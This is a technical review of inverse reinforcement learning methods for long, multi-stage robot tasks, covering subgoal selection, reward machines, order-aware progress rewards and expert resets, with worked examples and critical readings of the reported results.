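A person who knows the task can often name its subgoals. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) asked people to mark states that nearly every successful route must pass through, such as the doorway between two rooms. Their method, HI-IRL, begins with one or two full demonstrations. The agent then tries to reach each subgoal in turn. If it takes more steps than the shortest possible route plus a fixed allowance, the person demonstrates just that part of the task. The algorithm updates the reward using the new demonstration, along with the agent's failed attempts as examples of what to avoid.

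In three grid worlds and a parking task with about 5,000 states, this method generally needed fewer demonstrated steps than methods that required full demonstrations. The location of the subgoals mattered. Randomly chosen subgoals worked in a 12-by-12 grid, where some probably fell near a doorway, but failed in a 16-by-16 grid.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how much human effort the method saves, because a shortest-path algorithm produced all the demonstrations and people only marked the subgoals. A human expert would also have to watch the agent, notice where it is stuck, and set up the scene for a partial demonstration.

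### Subgoals where the agent's estimates disagree

The best next subgoal depends on what the agent can already do. For example, a robot that has never gripped a drawer's handle needs a target near the handle, then a later target once it can open the drawer reliably. CSIRL, the method in Liu, Qing and colleagues' *Curricular Subgoals for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), therefore chooses a new subgoal in each round of training. Like automatic discount scheduling, it extends the task as the agent improves, but by moving the subgoal instead of changing the discount factor.

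CSIRL trains five *critics*, which are neural networks that each estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state. They start from different random values and learn independently from the agent's experience. In states like those the agent has practised, their estimates tend to agree. In unfamiliar states, they have little data in common to pull them together, so their estimates tend to differ. The uncertainty of a state $s$ is the variance of the five estimates,

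$$U(s) = \mathrm{Var}\big(Q_1(s,a), \dots, Q_5(s,a)\big),$$

where the current policy supplies the action $a$. Each round begins with these steps:

1. Pick an expert trajectory and compute the uncertainty of each of its states.
2. Go through the states in order, keeping a running average of the uncertainty. It begins at $U(s_0)$, and each state $s_p$ updates it to $0.2$ times the old average plus $0.8\,U(s_p)$.
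3. Stop at the first state whose uncertainty is more than five times the running average before it. That state becomes the next subgoal.
4. If no state passes this test, end the training.

For example, if the uncertainties along a demonstration are 1, 1.2, 1.1, 1.5 and 9, the running average after the fourth state is about 1.42. The fifth state's uncertainty is 6.3 times that average, so it becomes the subgoal.

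The rule detects sudden jumps in uncertainty but can miss a gradual rise. Suppose the uncertainty doubles at every state. After ten states it is about 1,000 times its starting value, but the ratio in step 3 never exceeds 2.25 because the running average follows the latest values closely. CSIRL would find no subgoal and stop training, even though the agent has learned almost nothing about the end of the task. The rule therefore works best when stages have sharp boundaries, such as a grasp that either succeeds or fails.

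In the driving tasks, the subgoals the method chose look sensible. For taking the second exit of a roundabout, it placed successive subgoals at the entrance, the first exit (where the car had to keep going round), and the second exit.

*CRISP*, a recent method by Singh and Namboodiri, trains a high-level policy to set subgoals and a low-level policy to reach them. As the low-level policy changes, earlier subgoals stop matching what it can do, so CRISP relabels a few demonstrations to keep the subgoals within its reach.

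### The two parts of CSIRL's reward

The first part of CSIRL's local reward depends on how close the agent is to the subgoal $g$. Liu, Qing and colleagues measure this with the squared distance

$$\psi(s,g) = \|h(s) - h(g)\|^2,$$

where $h$ turns a state into a list of features. Their paper prints the reward as $\psi(s',g) - \gamma\psi(s,g)$, which would pay the agent for moving away. With $\gamma$ close to 1, a step that reduced the squared distance from 4 to 1 would earn about −3, while a step that increased it from 4 to 9 would earn about 5. The text describes the reward as guiding the agent towards the subgoal, so the two states are almost certainly in the wrong places. Swapping them gives

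$$r_m(s,a,s') = \psi(s,g) - \gamma\,\psi(s',g),$$

which is potential-based shaping with the potential $\Phi(s) = -\psi(s,g)$. Once the agent has passed the subgoal, the distance to the final state of the demonstration takes the place of the distance to $g$.

Shaping normally adds to a task reward, but CSIRL has no task reward for it to add to. While the agent is aiming at a single subgoal, the rewards over $N$ steps add up to

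$$\psi(s_0,g) - \gamma^N \psi(s_N,g).$$

Only the second term depends on what the agent does. If the potential were zero at the end, as the usual guarantee for shaping requires, every policy would earn the same return. CSIRL relies on the potential that remains when the episode stops, which in other settings is an error that needs correcting. This remaining term is small in a long episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a starting squared distance of 4, a robot that reaches the subgoal earns 4, and one that stands still for 200 steps earns about 3.5.

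The second part is an *intrinsic reward* $r_\omega(s,a,g)$, a neural network with parameters $\omega$ that learns which rewards make the agent act more like the expert. Suppose the expert steers left at a bend and the agent goes straight. Raising the reward for steering left makes the critics value that action more, and the policy then chooses it more often. CSIRL follows this chain backwards to find out how to change the reward. It measures the error

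$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat a - a)^2$$

between the agent's action $\hat a$ and the expert's action $a$ in demonstrated states, and computes the gradient as

$$\nabla_\omega \mathcal{L} = \nabla_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}\;\nabla_{\phi'}\theta'\;\nabla_\omega\phi',$$

where $\phi'$ and $\theta'$ are the parameters of the critics and the policy after their updates. Reading from right to left, the factors describe how the reward changes the critics, how the critics change the policy, and how the policy changes the error.

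Behavioural cloning reduces this same error, but CSIRL uses it to change the reward, and the agent still learns by practising. CSIRL therefore needs the expert's actions as well as the states.

### Results in driving and robot tasks

Liu, Qing and colleagues tested CSIRL on four simulated driving tasks, using 25 demonstrations from a planning algorithm. The car had to avoid hitting other cars while keeping up a high speed on a highway, passing a point where another lane merged, turning at an intersection, or taking the second exit of a roundabout. For comparison, soft actor-critic (SAC), the reinforcement learning algorithm inside CSIRL, trained on its own with a reward based on the distance to the real destination. The table shows the share of the route the car completed, averaged over five random seeds.

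| Method | Highway | Merge | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIRL | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| SQIL | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| GAIL | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| SAC with distance reward | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Random actions | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

CSIRL did far better than every other method on all four tasks, and with only one demonstration it still had a clear lead at the intersection and roundabout. The scores reflect how far the car gets on average rather than how often it finishes, so a car that always crashed three-quarters of the way round would score about the same as one that finished three times in four and otherwise crashed immediately.

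Results on the two robot tasks were less consistent. A simulated ant had to walk through a U-shaped maze, and a simulated hand had to pick up a ball and carry it to a target. In the maze, IQ-Learn did about as well as CSIRL, and both got roughly ten times the reward of the other IRL methods. IQ-Learn doesn't divide the task into stages, so a single reward was good enough there. In the ball task, CSIRL was the only method with a positive total reward.

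### Whether local rewards explain the improvement

Liu, Qing and colleagues attribute the other methods' failures to reward functions that cover the whole task, which let noise from one stage affect the reward in another. Their results are compatible with this explanation but don't establish it. On the roundabout, no other method completed more than 13% of the route, compared with 4% for random actions. Cars that cover so little of the route provide almost no training data from the later stages, so poor exploration could produce the same scores as a bad reward.

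SAC's result makes exploration a more plausible explanation. Its reward used the real destination, so there were no errors from reward inference, and SAC still scored only 0.06 to 0.11. But a distance reward can also encourage bad driving, for instance by drawing a car into traffic on the shortest path to its destination. SAC's low scores therefore show that the tasks are hard, but they don't identify the cause.

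The ablation doesn't settle the question either, because it removed only the intrinsic reward and kept the choice of subgoals. This version was close to full CSIRL on the merge task and competitive at the intersection and roundabout, though with more variation between runs. It did much worse on the highway. That task is mostly steady driving with no obvious sequence of stages, so it makes sense that subgoals alone would help least there.

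This reduced version is also the closest to a test of the subgoals. It trained SAC on a distance reward, and on three tasks it did far better than SAC rewarded for distance to the destination. The most obvious difference is that the subgoals move, but the two reward formulas also differ. A cleaner test would be to run CSIRL's own reward with the subgoal fixed at the final state. Another would be to give the car only the first part of each demonstration, as was done in the basketball task to show that later rewards interfered.

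### One reward for all the stages

*SC-AIRL* (2024) divides a long robot task into sub-tasks but uses the same reward function and a single critic for all of them. Standard AIRL can stop exploring too early and never learn the whole task, so SC-AIRL lets a person intervene during training to keep exploration going. It significantly outperformed its baselines on robot manipulation tasks. This suggests that dividing a task can help even when the reward stays the same, although the human interventions may account for part of the improvement.

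A shared critic may also help because many stages involve similar skills, such as moving the gripper without hitting the table. A critic trained on data from every stage doesn't have to learn these skills separately for each one.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TW-CRL*, avoid stage boundaries altogether and base the reward on time. Their method trains a network to predict a label for each state. In a successful episode of $T$ steps, the state at step $t$ gets the label $w(t)$, and in a failed episode it gets $-w(t)$, where

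$$w(t) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{e^{\alpha t}-1}{e^{\alpha T}-1}\right)^{t}$$

and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The label grows with time because later states are more likely to have decided the outcome. In a 200-step episode with $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, it is about 0.005 at step 100, 0.64 at step 150 and nearly 1 at step 170.

The failures help the agent avoid *trap states*, from which it can't recover. If a robot pushes an object off the table, it may receive no penalty at the time, but the rest of the episode is wasted. Methods that learn only from successes have no examples of such states. TW-CRL starts with successful demonstrations and adds the agent's own successes and failures during training.

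The method had the highest average return on seven of eight tasks and nearly tied with maximum entropy IRL on the eighth. In one maze with traps, it scored 201, compared with 114 for the best of the six other methods. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object to a target, it scored −35 and the next best method scored −76. Replacing the time-dependent labels with a constant 1 or −1 slowed learning and lowered the final return in both trap mazes. Because early states have labels close to zero, the agent was free to find shortcuts that no demonstration contained.

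In a task with a difficult early stage, the same labels could discourage a necessary step. Suppose the expert grips the drawer handle at step 40, while an untrained robot reaches the handle and keeps pulling without success until step 200. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the expert's state at the handle has a label of about 0, and the robot's last states there have labels close to −1. If the network can't distinguish these states, it learns a negative reward for being at the handle, even though the robot must reach it to succeed. Li and colleagues also count states that only a sufficiently good policy can escape as traps, but in a staged task, such a state may be the bottleneck that the robot most needs to practise. None of their experiments tests a long chain of stages like the drawer task.

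### Where the divisions fail

A change in motion is only indirect evidence of a new stage. If the expert swings the arm around a lamp in every demonstration, HIRL may turn that detour into a subgoal, and the robot would then have to repeat it even after someone moves the lamp. A new obstacle can also make a subgoal region unreachable. HIRL and SWIRL require the robot to reach the subgoals in order, so one unreachable region can prevent it from completing the task, even if another route exists. Demonstrations with the stages in different orders cause a similar problem.

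Krishnan and colleagues describe each subgoal region as covering an interval of time as well as part of the state space. A robot could therefore open a drawer correctly but too late for the subgoal to count.

Liu, Qing and colleagues describe their method, CSIRL, as unsuitable for tasks that repeat short skills. CSIRL compares the current state with the closest one in the demonstration. If the robot has to put three objects in the drawer, opening and closing it each time, similar states occur in all three rounds. Unless the state includes a count of the objects, the closest one could be from the wrong round.

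These methods also assume that the expert is optimal, because conflicting subgoals from flawed demonstrations can make exploration ineffective. An expert who sets an object down halfway, rests and picks it up again could add a subgoal that serves no purpose. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods for learning from suboptimal demonstrations have mostly not targeted long tasks. Its method learns from preferences between flawed demonstrations, and the paper reports that it significantly outperformed earlier methods of this kind in long and adversarial tasks.

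Even with the right boundaries and a perfect expert, a stage can end in a state that is unfit for the next. A robot might open the drawer fully but leave its arm across the opening. It would earn the full local reward for opening the drawer, but the policy for placing the object would have to start from a position that appears in no demonstration. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) addresses this in tasks such as assembling a table. It trains a separate policy for each sub-task on a mixture of the task's own reward and a GAIL reward, and encourages each policy to finish in states from which the next policy can start.

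HIRL and SWIRL have another way to correct bad stage endings, because they train one value function across all the stages. If leaving the arm across the drawer leads to failure later, the estimated value of that ending falls, and the robot learns to finish the first stage differently. But the robot must first reach the second stage often enough to discover which endings lead to failure.

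## Rewards that depend on which stages are already complete

A robot can close the drawer without putting anything in it, and from outside the task looks finished. A reward computed only from the current camera image must be the same whether or not the drawer is empty, and closing an empty drawer is much easier than filling it first. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain how a reward for visual progress can teach a robot to skip a stage.

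A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current step, meaning the state, the action and the next state. It is *non-Markovian* if it also depends on what happened earlier. A reward for having the object inside a closed drawer is Markovian if the state includes the object's position, but not if the robot has only the camera image. The closed drawer looks the same whether or not the object is inside, so the same image can need different rewards.

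Some tasks need memory even when the agent can observe everything, as in HIRL's two-goal grid or a patrol of rooms A, B, C and D in that order. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) distinguishes memory needed because observation is limited from memory needed because of the task's structure.

### Adding a record of completed stages

In both cases, the remedy is to add a record of progress, $u$, to the state. HIRL's vector of completed subgoals is one such record. A more general one is a *finite automaton*, which has a fixed set of nodes and rules for moving between them. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use automata to define rewards. A labelling function $L$ reports events such as "drawer open", and the automaton uses the current node and the event to choose the next node and the reward:

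$$u' = \delta_u(u, L(s')), \qquad r = \delta_r(u, L(s')).$$

The drawer task needs four nodes:

| Current node | Event | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Drawer opens | Open | 0 |
| Open | Drawer closes | Start | 0 |
| Open | Object goes in | Full | 0 |
| Full | Object comes out | Open | 0 |
| Full | Drawer closes | Finished | 1 |

Closing the drawer gives a reward of 0 at one node and 1 at another, even if the two images are identical. The reward depends only on the pair $(s,u)$, where $s$ is the state and the node $u$ records which stages are complete, so it is Markovian again and ordinary reinforcement learning applies. The policy also takes $u$ as an input and becomes $\pi(a \mid s,u)$.

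According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, a finite automaton with a single node can express any Markovian reward, but no finite automaton can express a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has reached a state.

### Learning the automaton from demonstrations

In those examples, a person writes the automaton. Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn it from demonstrations instead. Their method, SMIRL, has three steps:

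1. Search for an automaton, with a limited number of nodes, that makes the next label in the demonstrations as predictable as possible.
2. Run each demonstration through the automaton and record the node at every step.
3. Apply maximum entropy IRL to pairs of observations and nodes, so that each node gets its own reward.

The search minimises the sum of $\log |N_{u,l}|$ over all demonstrated steps, where $N_{u,l}$ is the set of labels that ever follow label $l$ at node $u$. For example, suppose the patrolling expert crosses unlabelled corridors between the four rooms. With a single node, a corridor step can lead to another corridor step or to any of the four rooms, so it adds $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ to the sum. With a node for each part of the patrol, the same step can lead only to another corridor step or to the next room, so it adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

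Saqur and colleagues tested SMIRL on five tasks in the Office Grid, a small simulated building. In Task 0, the agent had to reach one location without touching an obstacle. In Tasks 1 and 2, the agent had to fetch coffee or mail and deliver it to the office, and Task 3 required both deliveries. Task 4 was the patrol from A to D. SMIRL learned all five tasks, while ordinary maximum entropy IRL and Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning succeeded only on Task 0.

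The two baselines took the agent's position and the current label as input, but not whether the agent had already picked up the coffee, so they had to assign the same reward to reaching the office with or without the coffee. Comparing against them shows that the tasks need memory, but not that an automaton is the best kind, because neither baseline had any memory.

SMIRL also learned a six-node automaton for Task 3 when four nodes would have been enough. One unnecessary transition depended on passing location D, which the expert happened to cross on the way to the coffee. As with HIRL and the lamp, the method could treat an incidental part of the expert's route as a requirement.

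In a second set of tasks, a simulated arm had to touch coloured balls. SMIRL learned to touch four balls in order, to choose between two balls before touching a third, and to change target after a cancel signal. It failed on a task that combined these conditions, where the correct automaton has seven nodes, and did worse there than methods without an automaton. Saqur and colleagues suspect that the search converged on the wrong structure.

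*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses the expert's choices rather than the sequence of labels. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes of the automaton. The algorithm collects such pairs of histories and uses a logic solver to find the smallest automaton that separates every pair. The paper proves that histories of length $|S|u_{\max}^2$ are sufficient, where $u_{\max}$ is the largest number of nodes allowed. For a patrol with 16 cells and four nodes, that is 256 steps, but six were enough in practice.

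Even this evidence doesn't always identify a single automaton. In one of their block-stacking tasks, the robot had to build two arrangements in order while avoiding a third. The expert acted at random both after succeeding and after building the forbidden arrangement, since its actions could no longer affect the reward. Its behaviour therefore didn't show whether it had succeeded or failed, and more than 1,000 four-node automata fitted the data.

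All these methods need someone to supply the labelling function. The method in the 2026 paper by Shehab and colleagues removes that requirement by learning which cells share a label along with the automaton. In a 16-cell patrol task, the algorithm recovered both, up to the choice of names. Searching all histories of up to nine steps produced 414 million pairs, which took about 25 gigabytes to store. Choosing informative histories reduced this to 292,000 pairs and 0.15 gigabytes. But the method still assumes a finite list of states and knowledge of how the expert would act after each history. The method in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) learns the important events and the automaton directly from visual demonstrations.

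### ORCA

ORCA, the method of Huey and colleagues, keeps a record without labels or nodes. It treats every frame of a single demonstration video as a subgoal and estimates the probability that the robot has covered the frames in order. The probability that the robot's frame $o_t$ matches the demonstration's frame $\tilde o_j$ is

$$P_t(j) = e^{-\lambda\, d(o_t,\, \tilde o_j)},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the images and $\lambda$ is a constant. The *coverage* $C_t(j)$ is the estimated probability that the robot has covered the first $j$ frames in order by step $t$:

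$$C_t(j) = \max\big(C_{t-1}(j),\; P_t(j)\, C_t(j-1)\big).$$

The first term keeps the coverage the robot already had. The second multiplies the robot's coverage of the earlier frames by how well the robot matches frame $j$ now. If the demonstration has $J$ frames, the reward is $P_t(J)\, C_t(J-1)$, so the robot has to cover everything before the last frame and then stay at the last frame to keep earning reward.

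Suppose a demonstration has three frames: drawer open, object inside, drawer closed. A correct match has probability 0.9, and any other pair of frames has probability 0.1. One robot copies all three frames. Another opens the drawer, waits for a step and closes it empty.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of two frames, object placed | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Reward, object placed | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.729 |
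| Coverage of two frames, drawer empty | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Reward, drawer empty | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.081 |

A reward for resembling the last frame would give both robots 0.9 at step 3, but ORCA gives the first robot nine times as much as the second. The size of this difference depends on the image distance. If the object were so small that an empty open drawer matched the second frame with probability 0.7, the second robot would earn 0.567 for closing the drawer.

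Huey and colleagues give counterexamples for three ways of matching frames. Optimal transport ignores order, as their reversed route showed. Dynamic time warping preserves order but lets any number of the robot's frames match one demonstration frame, so a robot that stalls at the second subgoal can earn as much reward as one that finishes. Fu, Zhang and colleagues' timing-constrained transport assumes that the robot and the expert progress at similar speeds. If the demonstration is faster than the robot can move, a slow robot that never finishes can earn more reward than one that finishes.

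They also present proofs that ORCA gives more reward at a step if the robot has covered the previous subgoal, and more for moving towards the next subgoal than for staying put. The second result needs a qualification because its proof compares coverage but overlooks the change in how closely the robot's view matches the last frame. Suppose the demonstration shows a drawer closed, then open, then closed again, and open and closed frames match with probability 0.5. A robot that leaves the drawer closed gets a reward of $1 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. If it opens the drawer, it gets the same reward, $1 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The reward rises to 1 only when the robot closes the drawer again, so it still has to explore opening the drawer without an immediate gain.

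The main experiment used one video of each of ten Meta-World tasks. The first fifth of each video ran at normal speed and the rest ran five to ten times faster. The score was the number of steps on which the task was complete, divided by the expert's number. ORCA averaged 0.50, compared with 0.11 for timing-constrained transport and 0.04 for ordinary transport. A simpler way of tracking progress, which moved on to the next frame once the match passed a fixed threshold, scored 0.16. On basketball, every method scored close to zero.

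ORCA also needed a good starting policy, so the first half of its training used the timing-constrained transport reward and the second half used its own. With demonstrations at normal speed, it averaged 0.57 with this first phase and 0.33 without it, while ordinary transport scored 0.47. In the stick-push task, where the robot must push a bottle with a stick, the robot trained without the first phase pushed the bottle without picking up the stick. Its arm started near the stick, so it already had partial coverage of the early frames and could gain more by going straight to the later ones.

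In four tasks where a simulated humanoid had to hold its arms in a given position, preparation didn't help because the humanoid learned almost nothing from the transport reward. ORCA averaged about 63 successful steps out of 120 without preparation and 43 with it. The paper's main comparison is with timing-constrained transport, which averaged 6.6 steps, but ordinary transport averaged 14.7. Besides the video, the researchers used a reward for staying upright and a separate network trained to estimate joint positions.

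In Meta-World, Huey and colleagues gave the policy the fraction of the episode that had passed instead of the coverage values. This let the policy estimate future rewards reasonably well, but elapsed time is only a rough guide to progress, because a robot halfway through the episode may or may not have placed the object.

### RoboLongR

Successful demonstrations rarely show what happens when a robot skips a stage, so RoboLongR, a method by Chen and colleagues, creates such examples by reordering parts of those demonstrations. It trains a network to give a progress score between 0 and 1 based on all the images so far and a written instruction. The method cuts each demonstration into segments and, half the time, adds a copy with two neighbouring segments swapped. The copy keeps the original target scores until the first step out of order, and every target from that step on is zero.

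In the first round of training, the target at step $t$ of a demonstration with $T$ steps in their original order is $(t/T)^2$. If each of the three drawer stages takes a third of the episode, the target rises to 0.11 by the end of opening, 0.44 by the end of placing and 1 by the end of closing. In a copy with the order open, close, place, the target rises to 0.11 and then drops to zero. The closing images are the same in both versions, so the network has to use earlier images to distinguish the two versions. A second round of training moves the cuts to places where the predicted progress changes sharply.

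The network has direct access to the previous 100 frames, and a recurrent memory carries information from further back. Its score is the reward for improving a cloned policy. During this training, the algorithm flags any failed episode whose score ever exceeded 0.65. After three flagged failures in a row on the same task, it pushes every score in those episodes towards zero by updating the network to reduce the squared score, averaged over the steps of each episode and then over the three episodes.

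Chen and colleagues trained the reward on 88 tasks from RLBench, a benchmark for simulated robot arms, and on 4,000 recordings of real robots. They tested it on 18 longer tasks that were not in the reward's training data, with 20 demonstrations of each for cloning. RoboLongR succeeded in 31.8% of trials on average, compared with 7.8% for cloning alone. The best baseline, ReWiND, which learns a progress reward partly from demonstrations played backwards, reached 22.6%. The new tasks were partly familiar to the reward network, since the 88 training tasks included opening a drawer and closing one.

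RoboLongR's advantage over ReWiND was larger in tasks where the order of the stages mattered more. In nine tasks with strong dependencies, such as storing an item in a drawer or stacking cups, RoboLongR averaged 37.8% and ReWiND 23.6%. In nine tasks with more flexible orders, such as setting a table, the averages were 25.9% and 21.6%. This fits the idea that a memory of earlier stages helps, although the two groups also require different kinds of movement.

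A more direct test used 180 new demonstrations, each paired with a copy whose segments were out of order. RoboLongR gave the correctly ordered version a higher average score in 90% of pairs, compared with 55% for ReWiND. The average difference in score was 0.40 for RoboLongR and 0.04 for ReWiND.

Rearranging a video also creates sudden jumps where segments join, and the network could have learned to detect those. To check this, the researchers replaced a segment with the same stage from another demonstration, which creates a join but keeps the order. RoboLongR's score dropped by only 0.05. However, the joins were not identical in the two tests, and some of the out-of-order copies resembled those used in training. The 90% may therefore overstate how well the network recognises a missing stage in a robot's own attempts.

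Removing one component at a time showed how much each contributed:

| Version | Average success on 18 tasks |
|---|---|
| Full RoboLongR | 31.8% |
| Without the stage schedule | 29.8% |
| Without recurrent memory | 28.9% |
| Without correction after failures | 28.4% |
| Without shuffled stages | 24.3% |

The shuffled stages made the largest difference. Recurrent memory added only 2.9 points, perhaps because the network could still look back over 100 frames without it. The policy had no memory of earlier frames. It acted on the current images, the robot's position and a stage label that stayed fixed throughout an episode, so it could not distinguish between situations that looked the same, even if they earned different rewards.

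On a real robot arm, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials across four tasks, compared with 10 of 40 for ReWiND. When the task was to store an object in a drawer, RoboLongR succeeded in seven of ten trials and ReWiND in two of ten. With so few trials, the 95% intervals for the drawer task are wide, at 40–89% and 6–51%. The rewards in these tests were trained further on ten demonstrations of each task.

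### Other valid orders, recoveries and partial progress

Shuffled training treats the demonstrated order as the only correct one. That works for the drawer, but someone setting four items on a table can place them in 24 orders, and RoboLongR may learn to give zero reward to most of them. It still had a higher average than ReWiND on all nine flexible tasks, so this drawback didn't outweigh the benefits there. A reward that also counted the other orders as correct might have done better still.

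An automaton can be too strict in the same way. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, give an example in which an agent can build a bridge from wood and iron or from wood and grass. An automaton based on a single plan may force the agent to fetch iron when grass is closer. They prove that the best policy under an automaton that allows every valid plan gets at least as much reward as the best policy under one based on a single plan. But listing every plan requires a description of what each action needs and achieves, and demonstrations that always use the same order can't show whether the order matters.

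A reward can also go wrong when the robot recovers from a mistake. Suppose the robot closes the drawer too soon, reopens it, puts the object in and closes it again. The drawer automaton returns to its start node and later gives the full reward. ORCA's coverage never falls, so the early closing does no lasting harm. RoboLongR's training assigns zero to everything after the first out-of-order step, so its score may stay low throughout a successful recovery.

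ORCA's coverage never falls, which causes the opposite error when the robot undoes a stage. In the three-frame example, a robot that puts the object in, takes it out again and closes the drawer still has a coverage of 0.81, so it earns 0.729 for closing an empty drawer. HIRL's vector has the same weakness, because its entries never return to 0. An automaton avoids this error only if it includes a transition for the object coming out, which successful demonstrations would rarely show.

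RoboLongR's correction also requires knowing whether each practice episode succeeded. A simulator can check this automatically, but training on real robots meant judging 120 episodes per task. Success labels alone weren't enough, since a policy trained only on a reward for final success reached 6.8%, slightly below cloning.

A failure label doesn't show where the attempt went wrong. If a robot opens the drawer and places the object correctly three times but never fully closes the drawer, the correction lowers the scores for opening and placing as well. Chen and colleagues warn that this can suppress valid progress and make the reward drift, and the correction step includes no successful demonstrations to counteract it. The correction can also miss failures, because a robot that lingers at a score of 0.6 never reaches the threshold of 0.65.

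## Starting practice from states in the demonstrations

Standard IRL uses demonstrations only to choose the reward, but the demonstrations also record which states lead to success. In a simulator, a robot that can't yet open the drawer can start an episode from the state just after the expert opened it, and practise putting the object in. Starting an episode this way is called an *expert reset*.

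With expert resets, the learner can practice a stage without first completing the earlier ones. In the ten-stage task with a success rate of 0.5 at each stage, about two of 1,024 ordinary episodes reach the last stage. If the starting points are spread evenly over the ten stages, about 205 do.

The idea predates its use in IRL. In 2003, Bagnell and colleagues introduced policy search by dynamic programming, which trains policies from the last step to the first, using states a good policy would visit. Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, by starting it near the end of a single demonstration and moving the starting point earlier as the agent improved. Both methods relied on a known reward.

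### MMDP and NRMM

Swamy and colleagues brought expert resets to IRL. Their first algorithm, moment matching by dynamic programming (MMDP), trains a separate policy for each time step, beginning with the last. For step $t$, it does the following:

1. Start from a state that the expert reached at step $t$.
2. Take a random action, then follow the policies already trained for the later steps until the episode ends.
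3. Repeat this many times to learn where each action leads.
4. Choose the policy for step $t$ that comes closest to the expert's action under the least favourable candidate reward, assuming that the trained policies finish the episode in both cases.

The later policies stay fixed, so the algorithm only has to choose one action at a time and never searches through whole sequences.

For a 200-step task, no-regret moment matching (NRMM) trains a single policy instead of a separate one for each of the 200 steps. It picks a random step, starts from an expert state at that step, takes a random action and follows the current policy to the end. It then updates the policy using the records from every round so far.

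Either algorithm needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{T^3|A|^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal F|}{\delta}$$

interactions per round to bring that round's training error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of possible policies and $|\mathcal F|$ the number of candidate rewards. Doubling the horizon multiplies this by eight, whereas it squares the $|A|^T$ interactions that standard IRL can need.

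MMDP chooses a reward for each time step, using the partial episodes that follow a reset. NRMM still compares complete episodes with the demonstrations, because Swamy and colleagues proved that this gives less noisy estimates than comparing partial ones. If few complete episodes get as far as closing the drawer, a robot using NRMM might practise that stage hundreds of times after resets while the reward player gets almost no examples of it. The reward for that stage could therefore stay poor despite all this practice.

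### Why expert states are not enough

A policy whose training episodes all start from expert states can fail when it has to start from the beginning of the task. One early mistake can take it to states it hasn't learned to handle.

To see how much this can cost, suppose the expert controls the robot up to step $t$ and the learned policies then take over. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the training error for step $t$, which MMDP divides by $T$. Handing over one step earlier loses at most $T\epsilon_t$ of the return. Moving the handover from the last step back to the first therefore gives

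$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} T\epsilon_t \;=\; \bar\epsilon\, T^2,$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the average error. With 200 steps and an average error of 0.001, the bound allows a gap of 40, when no episode can earn more than 200. NRMM has the same bound, with $\bar\epsilon$ averaged over rounds. Swamy and colleagues also found tasks where the loss really is of this size, so a cleverer proof couldn't remove the square.

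To keep the gap constant as tasks get longer, the error must shrink like $1/T^2$. The bound on total practice for MMDP then grows like $T^8$, which is polynomial but far too loose to predict how long a real robot would need to practice.

Behavioural cloning has a similar worst case, but Swamy and colleagues give an example where MMDP does better. The agent moves along a track with three rows. At each step it can go up, go down or stay in its row, and it earns a reward of 1 in either of the top two rows. The expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step moves the agent down 10% of the time, and every later policy keeps it in its row. In a 200-step episode, an agent that makes this mistake loses about 199 steps of reward.

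A policy cloned from the expert goes straight at the first step, so the agent loses about 20 on average. MMDP tries out the later policies before choosing the first action. It can find that going up is safer, because the agent then stays in the top two rows even if it goes down at the second step.

The result in this example depends on which rewards the algorithm considers. The expert never visits the top row, so a reward for the middle row alone fits the demonstrations equally well, and under that reward going up would lose reward. MMDP finds the safer action only if its candidate rewards give the top two rows the same value.

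### Mixing expert resets with ordinary starts

The third algorithm, FILTER, uses an expert reset with probability $\alpha$ and an ordinary start otherwise. With $\alpha = 1$ it is NRMM, and with $\alpha = 0$ it is close to standard IRL. The ordinary starts let the agent practise in the states that its own mistakes lead to. For at least one of the policies it produces,

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi) \;\le\; \min\big(\bar\epsilon\, T^2,\; \bar\epsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}\, T\big),$$

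where $\bar\epsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$ measures the error from ordinary starts.

The second term is less of an improvement than it looks, because $\bar\epsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is defined as the average gap between expert and learner under the least favourable reward, divided by $T$. The bound therefore adds little beyond the fact that the best policy is at least as good as the average one. It doesn't guarantee that FILTER will make this error small with less practice than standard IRL. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily prove more, because good performance on a mixture of starting states doesn't ensure good performance on either kind.

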